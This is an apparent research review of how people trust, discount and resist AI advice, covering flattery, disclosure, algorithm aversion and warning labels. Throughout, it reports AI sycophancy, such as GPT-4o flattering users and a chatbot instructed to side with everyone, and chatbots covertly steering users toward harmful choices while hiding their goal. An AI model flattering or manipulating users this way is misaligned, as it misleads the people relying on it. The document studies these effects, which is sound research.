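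Chan and Sengupta argue that considered opinions become harder to bring to mind after a delay, so the automatic liking has more influence. Scientific American reports that automatic attitudes predicted people's stated intention to shop at the store better than their considered opinions did. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because at least one of the studies had only 55 students, according to HKUST.

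When participants read that the store had high prices or a limited range, their considered opinion of it fell but their automatic liking did not. Writing about one of their own good qualities before seeing the leaflet reduced this automatic liking, and writing about something they wanted to change in themselves increased it. Flattery seems to work best on people who feel in need of it, and knowing that it is insincere does not meet that need. The same may apply to the insincere computer praise that Du and colleagues describe.

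An observer's dislike of flattery does not always reflect good judgment. HKUST (2016) describes four later experiments in which people saw a salesperson flatter another customer. The researchers argued that observers react badly even to flattery they have no reason to suspect, because they envy the person receiving it. Someone who sees a colleague praised may therefore discount the praise too much, while the colleague may discount it too little.

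### Advisers who declare a conflict of interest

An adviser could help listeners apply the right discount by disclosing a conflict of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and advised people who had seen it only briefly from a distance. Some advisers earned more if their listener estimated the jar's value accurately, and others if the listener's estimate was high. The researchers told some listeners how their adviser was paid.

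People generally discounted biased advice too little, even after learning of the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure also made the advice worse. Advisers who knew that listeners had been warned felt freer to exaggerate, and had a reason to, since exaggerating would offset the discount they expected.

Suppose the bakery needs an oven of size 50. The salesman says 60, and the owner, who is mildly suspicious, takes off 4 and buys a 56. If the salesman first admits that he earns more on bigger ovens, he might say 70, and the owner might take off 12 and buy a 58. The owner has tripled the discount, but the oven is now 8 too big instead of 6. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the owner would have expected the extra exaggeration and allowed for it.

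*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined advisers in two further studies and listeners in a third, which again found that disclosure can backfire when people do not discount enough. Another study suggested a remedy, since people discounted biased advice more adequately when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. The comparison helps listeners judge how much to discount, which is hard to do when they know only that the adviser is biased.

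Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments are unrealistic. Disclosure works best in experiments that make it unusually clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think disclosed conflicts are still dangerous in medicine, where a doctor's bias may be sincere. They also report the opposing argument that feedback, sanctions and social norms can reduce the harmful effects of disclosure outside the laboratory.

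Disclosure can even make people follow advice that they trust less. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments on this effect. Learning of an adviser's conflict of interest could lower people's trust in the advice while making them feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. For example, a patient who knows that a doctor earns a fee for a procedure may worry that refusing it would deny the doctor the money.

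Hovland and Weiss's students, by contrast, had no relationship with Pravda, and nothing depended on whether they agreed with it. The closest test with AI is Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, where people trusted a reply less when it was attributed to an AI, but the attribution did not reduce the reply's influence on them, even immediately after they read it.

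## What happens to trust after people see or hear of an AI failure?

An adviser may disclose a conflict of interest, but users mostly learn about an assistant's faults by catching a mistake themselves or reading about one. Suppose the bakery owner finds that the assistant approved a calculation with an obvious error. The owner has reason to doubt the assistant's approval of other calculations, but much less reason to doubt its objections, another company's assistant, or its ability to translate a menu.

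### Abandoning the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested what people do after watching a forecaster make mistakes. In the first of five experiments, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer. They read facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each one's later percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

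Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts compared with the actual outcomes. Others saw the results of 15 of their own forecasts, saw both sets of results, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

Among people who saw both sets of results, the model's forecasts missed by an average of 23 percentiles and their own missed by 27. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when people ranked US states by airline passengers, although the model's errors on that task were about half as large as theirs. It also happened when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely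 to choose it.

People seemed to lose more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than in themselves after seeing their own. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own results made less difference to people's confidence in themselves (2.47 compared with 2.70), a difference that was not statistically significant.

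Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because participants had read that thoughtful analysts built the model and may have expected it to miss by less than 23 percentiles. But the bonus depended on which forecaster was better, so disappointment with the model was no reason to choose a worse one. After seeing the model perform, participants were about equally confident in both forecasters, and most chose the human. A bakery owner who stops using an AI assistant after one bad answer makes the same mistake if the owner's checking is worse than the assistant's.

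### Preferring the algorithm until it errs

Other experiments have found a preference for algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that it was 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. The true weight was 164. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. The results were similar when people forecast the popularity of songs and predicted romantic attraction. When 119 academics were asked to predict the attraction result, they expected people to prefer human advice.

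Logg and colleagues then used the airline task from Dietvorst's group but showed participants no past results. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. This fits the earlier experiments, where people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or had no clear preference. People therefore seem willing to use an algorithm until they see it make mistakes, though less willing if the alternative is their own judgment. But Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after seeing it err.

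People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In another of their experiments, the algorithm averaged the estimates of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt its answer almost entirely, but they moved only 34% of the way towards it. Participants who received one random person's estimate moved 24% of the way, when about 50% would have been best, so their shortfall was smaller.

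### Newer evidence

Reviews from 2025 suggest that neither preference is universal. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than one to an AI about 56% of the time. The paper describes the aversion as dependent on context, quick to change and often a product of how researchers study it.

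*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people favour AI if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for advice tailored to the individual. Otherwise, they favour humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 results from 327 studies and likewise concluded that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance. If this is right, a visible mistake damages trust most on tasks such as bookkeeping, where people use AI because they believe it is capable.

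These averages compare AI with humans and do not show how a failure changes people's minds. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), a recent replication, does not show this either, but it suggests a remedy. It asked 280 people to predict bicycle rentals and told them that a model's predictions missed by about 80 bicycles on average. People were more willing to use the model if they could adjust its predictions, as Dietvorst's group had found in a follow-up study. Showing them how the model worked made no significant difference. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found a modest average benefit of 0.23. Users of a chat assistant can already accept part of an answer and change the rest, so they may be less inclined to abandon it than participants who could not adjust the model's forecasts.

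In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how people react to different numbers of errors by a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each of the 577 participants saw ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Under the bidding rules, they did best by offering exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

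| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

*The last column multiplies the 50-cent prize by the share of attempts that succeeded.*

People bid less after seeing more failures, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value in the last column fell by 20. They undervalued the reliable tool most. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted they could do it well, and some may have disliked gambling. Still, their bids look more like a general reluctance to bet on the tool than a sharp reaction to each error. The experiment had no human adviser, so it does not test whether people would have forgiven a person more readily.

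### Misses and false alarms

A smoke alarm can fail by staying silent during a fire (a miss) or by going off when there is no fire (a false alarm). After several false alarms, people become slower to act when the alarm sounds, which automation researchers call a loss of compliance. After a miss, people stop treating silence as a sign of safety and start checking for themselves. Researchers call this a loss of reliance, using the word more narrowly than usual.

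An assistant that checks someone's reasoning is a kind of alarm for mistakes, which sounds when the assistant objects and stays silent when it agrees. Agreeing with a mistake is therefore a miss, and objecting to correct reasoning is a false alarm. The formula for the sycophantic assistant shows that sycophancy affects misses and false alarms very differently.

| Assistant | Agrees with a wrong conclusion (miss) | Objects to a right conclusion (false alarm) |
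|---|---|---|
| Never agrees automatically | 10% | 10% |
| Agrees automatically in half of its replies | 55% | 5% |
| Also objects automatically in one reply in ten | 54% | 14% |

*Honest judgments are right 90% of the time.*

A sycophantic assistant misses far more problems and raises fewer false alarms, so an owner who discovers the sycophancy should rely less on its agreement but comply with its objections no less than before. The owner should comply less with objections only if they come from the last assistant.

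People may not keep reliance and compliance separate. Someone whose smoke alarm failed to sound during a kitchen fire might throw it away, even though it had never given a false alarm. The forecasting experiments can't show whether users of a sycophantic assistant would likewise reject the replies they could still trust. The model's forecasts were either too high or too low, so participants had no trustworthy kind of reply to keep using.

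### From one system to the next

Distrust can also spread to systems that did not fail. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this with 3,724 people. Several used real news stories, including one about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Some participants read that an algorithm was responsible, as in the original story, and others that a person was. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get benefits wrong.

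People expected the second algorithm to fail more than they expected the second person to (5.32 compared with 4.84 out of 7). The gap was about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In another experiment, scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference to the effect.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are much alike. When they told participants that states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the rated likelihood that the second algorithm would fail fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the rating for a person. The effect also disappeared when participants read that a human would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

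The distrust could cost people money. Parents and expectant parents who read about a failed algorithm reported a lower likelihood of applying for family benefits calculated by an algorithm than those who read the same story about a person. Every group in the experiments read bad news, so the results do not show how much the stories themselves raised expectations of failure.

*The AI Double Standard* (2024) similarly found that when one AI did something that seemed harmful, people thought morally worse of other AIs. In the first of two experiments, this effect did not differ significantly between AIs and humans. In the second, which had 684 participants and gave the wrongdoer a name, disapproval spread from one AI to other AIs but not from one human to other humans. Automation researchers have reported a comparable effect with warning devices, where one faulty alarm can lower trust in working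 alarms beside it.

It is sometimes reasonable to generalise from one AI's failure to others. Two states' benefit systems may share nothing, but the big chat assistants are trained on similar kinds of human feedback and, as Cheng and colleagues found, often share a bias towards the user. News about GPT-4o's sycophancy is therefore some evidence about Claude or Gemini, but it is weak evidence about how much to discount their agreement, because sycophancy rates differ widely between models.

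Distrust might also spread from one task to another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people infer too much from an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy. An assistant that miscounts the letters in a word may still be good at finding errors in a contract.

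Anthis and colleagues also tested this by making the drawing tool fail on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more, but the bids did not differ significantly (23 cents compared with 25). People may think worse of an AI for failing at a simple task without using it any less.

### Looking for weaknesses on purpose

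If people learn the wrong lesson from accidental failures, deliberately showing them an AI's weaknesses might teach a better one. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants judged each review, saw an AI's verdict with the words that influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews before a training exercise and ten after it, and the AI was correct on eight of the ten each time.

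In the exercise, participants looked for faults in the AI's verdicts and highlights on eight more reviews. After each review, they learned whether the AI had been right and which highlights they should have corrected. The researchers hoped this would show people when to trust the AI.

The exercise did not seem to help. Participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% of the time afterwards. They also got no better at resisting the AI's mistakes, keeping a correct answer against wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 64% before. Their overall accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, whereas following the AI every time would have given them 80%.

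The order of the examples may have mattered. Among people who saw the AI's worst performances first, the share who switched to its correct answers fell from 43% to 29%. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The exercise may have contributed to any drop in reliance, because the AI was wrong on half of the exercise's reviews and only a fifth of the others. Anyone who learned from these examples would have underestimated the AI. But participants' estimates of its accuracy hardly changed. They thought it was right about six times in ten both before and after, so they were already underestimating it. Publicity also overrepresents failures, on a larger scale, because an assistant's correct replies rarely make the news.

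Tiredness could be a simpler explanation for some of the decline, since the study took 51 minutes on average. A control group of 57 people judged the same eight reviews without any feedback, and their changes in reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. The study by He and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the training did not produce the hoped-for improvement, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

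### When the failure is in the news

The news experiments by Longoni and colleagues come closest to the situation of someone who reads about GPT-4o's sycophancy. But their participants read about an Arkansas algorithm that was simply wrong, whereas someone who reads about sycophancy learns which replies to doubt.

None of these experiments measured how news of sycophancy affects people's use of correct feedback. Researchers could test this by giving some people an article about GPT-4o's sycophancy and others an unrelated article, then having everyone ask an assistant to check their work. The publicity would have worked well if the first group gave less weight only to unwarranted agreement, but if they also ignored correct objections, it would have led them to discount the assistant's feedback in general.

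Surveys and usage figures from the weeks around the rollback are not enough to answer this question. A survey might show that trust in ChatGPT fell, but not which replies people had stopped believing. The number of users could rise while many of them took ChatGPT's advice less seriously, or fall because people moved to an equally flattering assistant.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to AI errors, describes an experiment in which information about the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims. The bakery owner could likewise read an article about GPT-4o, think less of chatbots, and still believe the next one that praised the plan for Mondays.

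### How quickly trust comes back

Trust can change with each new result. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 written cases with a simulated AI, learned the correct diagnosis after each one, and rated their trust in the AI. When a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, the doctor's latest trust rating was a good predictor of whether they would accept the AI's diagnosis. When their trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. Trust ratings were not randomly assigned, so some of the gap could reflect differences between doctors. Still, the results suggest that a failure can affect the next decision even if the AI's next answer is right.

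In an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, cited by Anthis and colleagues, even a few confidently wrong answers to maths and trivia questions damaged users' trust, which then recovered very slowly. Longoni and colleagues cite evidence that people penalise an algorithm no more than a human for its mistakes if the algorithm can learn. Users might therefore forgive an assistant sooner if they believe an update has fixed the problem, whether or not it has.

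Trust can reasonably be slow to recover after a mistake. Suppose a user is 80% sure that an assistant is a good one, which is right 90% of the time, rather than a poor one, which is right 60% of the time. The poor assistant is four times as likely to make a mistake, so one mistake should reduce the user's confidence that the assistant is good to 50%. The good assistant is only 1.5 times as likely to answer correctly, so it takes four correct answers in a row to bring that confidence back above 80%.

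Distrust that comes from the news may instead stop affecting people's beliefs too soon, as seemed to happen with the Pravda article in Hovland and Weiss's study. The owner could remember for years that GPT-4o flattered users but stop allowing for it within a month.

After a sycophantic failure, an objection from the assistant can be a better reason to trust it again than a series of correct approvals. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to have a sycophancy rate of 0.2 or 0.8, and then catches it approving a wrong conclusion. The chance that it has the lower rate falls from 50% to about 25%. If it then approves ten conclusions that turn out to be right, that chance should fall further, to about 15%, because the more sycophantic assistant is almost twice as likely to approve all ten. If it instead objected once, the chance would rise from 25% to 58%, provided that it never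 objects automatically. A user who only counts correct answers would regain trust during the ten approvals without good reason.

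## Do warnings about AI bias change its influence?

An on-screen warning can reach every user, including those who haven't seen news about sycophancy. Two large experiments from 2026 tested such warnings, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a warning made people think slightly worse of a flattering chatbot but did not reliably change what they believed after talking to it. In the other, a warning roughly halved the effect of a chatbot meant to change people's political views.

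### A banner above a flattering chatbot

To study warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited people who had been in one of four kinds of dispute, such as one about leaving someone out. The 2,610 people in the final analysis each talked to a version of GPT-4o about their dispute for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, so it sided with every user.

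About a quarter of the participants saw no warning. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout:

- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A statement that the chatbot is AI, followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The second banner, plus a statement that this behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The other two had small effects. They lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered both trust in its performance and ratings of its objectivity by 0.11.

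Effects on people's view of the conflict were smaller still.

| Banner | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| May agree, and this does harm | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

*Differences from people who saw no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. A useful warning would lower the first measure and raise the second.*

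None of these differences is statistically significant, but a small benefit from the banners is still possible. The researchers had decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15. Only one of the four results for the two banners about sycophancy, the last in the table, meets that standard.

Even with any such benefit, users would probably still discount the chatbot's agreement far too little. This chatbot would have sided with anyone, so its verdict carried no information and users should have ignored it completely. The banner's warning was only that it "may" agree with people who are wrong. Chandra and colleagues simulated a perfect reasoner that knew how a chatbot flattered but not how often, and even that reasoner was sometimes misled.

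The banner's wording also lets users believe the warning but decide that it doesn't apply to them. For example, someone who is sure they treated their sister fairly can conclude that the warning is irrelevant because they are not wrong this time. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, citing evidence that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

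They also suggest that flattery works through feelings that a warning doesn't change. People who saw the banners felt just as understood, validated and cared for as those who did not. Similarly, Chan and Sengupta's department store leaflet left people liking the store even though they recognised the flattery.

### A warning before a political argument

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some people a warning before they talked to a chatbot. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasise one side of an issue. A control group saw no warning.

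In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined their answers to four questions about housing with their choice between two charities for a $100 donation. In the second study, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Both chatbots argued against the person's initial view. If that view was between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale, the researchers chose at random which side the chatbot argued.

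The warning reduced movement towards the chatbot's position by 1.81 points in the first study (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second, the reduction was 3.23 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (−0.04 to 6.51). For another group in the second study, which also learned which side the chatbot would take, the reduction was 3.50 points (0.06 to 6.93), so the extra detail made little difference.

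Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage reduction in attitude change for each topic or style of argument, and found that the warnings cut it by 48.1% on average (36.8% to 59.5%). Combining the results in points instead gives a reduction of 2.06 on the 100-point scale (0.73 to 3.40). The warnings therefore removed a large share of what was often a modest change.

The percentage may understate how much persuasion the warning prevented. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, and here a milder answer usually counted as movement towards the chatbot's side. If this tendency accounted for 2 points of movement with or without a warning, a warning that cut total movement from 8 points to 4 would have cut persuasion from 6 points to 2, a reduction of two-thirds rather than half.

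General trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100 compared with the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant (interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69). This is consistent with the fall in trust that Ibrahim and colleagues found, because their participants rated the particular chatbot they had just used. A bakery owner could become suspicious of one assistant's praise without trusting AI in general any less.

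### How far apart the results are

A cut of 48% and a difference of 0.09 standard deviations may be closer than they sound. Orchinik and Rand measured the warning's effect as a share of how far the chatbot moved people, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured it against how much people differ from one another. Ibrahim and colleagues could not have calculated a percentage cut, because everyone in their study used the sycophantic chatbot and nobody rated beforehand how right they felt.

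If the flattery raised people's belief that they were in the right by 0.4 standard deviations, a warning that halved this influence would have lowered the belief by 0.2, which is at the edge of what the confidence intervals allow. The results therefore rule out a halving only if the flattery's effect was larger than 0.4 standard deviations.

The difference between the studies could therefore be partly due to measurement. But the sycophancy banners show no clear sign of working, and other experiments help explain why they might not.

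### Agreement and opposition

People may find it easier to use a warning about AI bias when a chatbot disagrees with them than when it praises them. Someone who hears an argument against their own view usually has objections ready, and the warning gives them a reason to use those objections, while a user whom the chatbot has just praised has nothing to object to.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that people argued back when warned that ChatGPT was biased. They studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk each person out of that view. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others also read about political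 donations by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

The shorter warning reduced persuasion by 23% (9% to 35%) and the longer one by 28% (16% to 40%). People who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, but were not noticeably more dismissive of it. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test a warning that ChatGPT favoured the person's own party, which would have been closer to a warning about sycophancy.

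*Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) tested warnings against sycophancy in political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused. This result is important for explaining the conflict because the study was about politics, like Orchinik and Rand's, but its chatbot was sycophantic and the warnings failed.

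Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, give some reason to doubt that warnings work only against unwelcome arguments. They had a chatbot argue for a policy whether or not the user already supported it. Telling people about the chatbot's purpose reduced its influence, and they found no evidence that this effect depended on people's initial support for the policy. But the result may not apply to a chatbot that adopts whatever view the user expresses.

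### Personal and political matters

Another possibility is that people can discount arguments about the minimum wage more easily than reassurance about their own behaviour. Sycophancy about a quarrel affects how people see themselves, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, whereas misinformation usually concerns something external.

However, warnings can work in personal conversations. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday subjects. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, these participants also saw a tag on each manipulative reply. Clicking the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained the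 tactic and named the hidden aim it might serve.

People with these disclosures moved an average of 3.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people without them. The disclosures were much more intrusive than a banner, and they would be hard to copy in a real product because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels hardly agreed with those of human readers.

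Smith and colleagues' chatbot also pushed people towards beliefs they had initially tended to doubt, rating them about 36 out of 100 on average. A warning worked when a chatbot steered people on personal subjects, but not when one flattered them about politics. This suggests that the chatbot's behaviour matters more than the subject, although advice about money is less personal than a judgment on how someone treated a friend.

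Whether a warning works may also depend on which outcome is measured. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the disclosures kept people from changing their minds, but people became about 11 points more confident in their answers whether or not they saw the disclosures. Marvel and Ju measured overconfidence, and sycophancy often works by making people surer of a view they already hold. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* also reports that agreeable chatbots made people's political views more extreme and made people more certain of them. A warning that keeps people from changing their minds may therefore do little about sycophancy's main effect.

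### What people learn from the warning

Some warnings give users almost no new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups before they chatted with a bot that was campaigning for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and the third saw the label and the bot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label, and 6.3 with the label and instructions. The label alone made no difference, but adding the instructions cut the bot's influence by about half.

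At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information. But labels do not seem to reduce persuasion even when the information is new. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), only 31% of people who read an unlabelled political message thought an AI had written it. Adding a label changed the message's effect by 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96).

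Vague statements about bias do not seem to work either. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned one group that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The warning had no detectable effect on persuasion. Orchinik and Rand's general warning also did not mention a particular bias, but it told people that someone might have prompted the AI to manipulate them.

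| What the chatbot did | What people learned from the warning | Effect on the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Took the user's side in a quarrel | It may agree when the user is wrong | None detected |
| Campaigned for a policy | It is an AI | None detected |
| Campaigned for a policy | It is an AI with instructions to persuade | Cut by about half |
| Challenged a view about economics | AI may be biased | None detected |
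| Challenged a view about economics | It may be biased against the user's party | Cut by 23% to 28% |
| Mostly opposed the user's political view | AI can be prompted to persuade | Cut by 46% |
| Steered users giving it everyday problems | Which replies used manipulative tactics, and why | Cut by 78% |

*The 46% is for Orchinik and Rand's general warning alone.*

The warnings that worked gave people reason to think the chatbot was working against them, either for someone else's purpose or for a rival political side. The sycophancy banners described a chatbot that would be too kind, which may be why people trusted it less but did not resist its influence. The banners did not mention that Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot had instructions to side with the user.

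These explanations are hypotheses, because no single study varied agreement, subject, wording and outcome separately. The studies also used different chatbots, and some showed the warning before the conversation while others kept it on the screen. A better test would use one chatbot and one set of issues, and randomly assign the chatbot to support or oppose each user's view. Some users would see a vague warning, and others would learn exactly what the researchers had told the chatbot to do. Measuring belief and confidence before and after the conversation would show which the warning had changed.

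### What the law requires

Existing disclosure laws mostly concern whether users know they are talking to a machine. The California Legislature's 2025 law, *CA SB243*, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must clearly notify users that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, would have required a reminder for every user at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

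The final law keeps regular reminders only for users the operator knows are minors. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must tell these users that they are talking to an AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. They must also disclose that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for minors.

Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a New York Senate bill, S9051B, among the proposals that rely on warnings to protect users. The bill's title describes a ban on AI companion features considered unsafe for minors, which goes further than a warning. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required since August 2, 2026, that people know when they are talking to an AI.

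None of the experiments gives lawmakers reason to expect that an AI notice will protect users from sycophancy. California's law requires the notice only when people might mistake the chatbot for a human or when the user is known to be a minor. The notice may still be worthwhile, because someone who has confided in what they thought was a person has a strong interest in knowing it was a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not test that benefit, since almost all of their participants already knew.

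Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also suggest requiring operators to disclose a chatbot's persuasive purpose. They point to EU rules that require political advertisements to name their sponsors. They say such disclosures should be binding and open to audit because a campaign could lie about its purpose. They add that people may stop noticing the disclosures after repeated exposure.

A law requiring operators to declare an assistant's persuasive purpose would do little about ordinary sycophancy. An assistant that learned to flatter from user ratings may have no sponsor and no instruction to flatter, so its operator could truthfully declare that it has no persuasive purpose. A law could instead require operators to publish how often the assistant endorses wrong claims. That would give users something closer to the sycophancy rate they need, although none of these experiments tested whether users would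 use it.

Stronger warnings also risk making people reject good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants learned to resist ChatGPT when it was presenting the consensus among economists, and the longer warning slightly lowered their general trust in chatbots. Lessons about AI can have a similar effect. A 15-minute exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) made people harder to persuade for both ethical and unethical purposes. If a warning makes the bakery owner argue with every reply, the owner may reject an objection that should have stopped the plan to close on Mondays.

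## Does scepticism remove only wrong answers, or right ones too?

A warning that makes people harder to persuade is useful only if they still accept correct advice. Orchinik and Rand's warning cut a chatbot's influence by about half, but that figure alone doesn't show whether people became better at spotting bad arguments or just resisted all arguments. To find out, researchers have to compare how people respond to correct and incorrect advice.

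### Telling discernment from bias

A radar operator who reports more blips as planes will miss fewer planes but also mistake more static for planes. As Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*, people face the same trade-off when they sort true news from false, or good investments from bad. Signal detection theory separates how well someone tells the two apart from how readily they say yes.

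Signal detection theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the user an impression of how good it is, and that the user accepts advice that seems good enough to pass a cut-off. Right advice seems better than wrong advice on average, but the two overlap. Discernment depends on how far apart right and wrong advice seem, and response bias depends on where the user sets the cut-off. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, stress that discernment and response bias are independent, so people can raise the cut-off without getting better at telling right from wrong.

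Researchers calculate both from the share of right advice that people accept (H) and the share of wrong advice that they accept (F). They convert each share to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. For example, z is 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The measure of discernment, d′, is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The measure of response bias, c, is negative for someone inclined to accept advice and positive for someone inclined to reject it. Both measures assume that people's impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width.

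Suppose the bakery owner accepts 90% of an assistant's right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. After reading about sycophancy, the owner might become warier of everything the assistant writes, or learn to recognise its wrong advice.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions if half the advice is wrong | Correct decisions if a tenth is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
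| At first | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 70.0% | 86.0% |
| After blanket scepticism | 75% | 27% | 1.28 | −0.03 | 74.0% | 74.8% |
| After real learning | 90% | 25% | 1.96 | −0.30 | 82.5% | 88.5% |

*A correct decision is accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice.*

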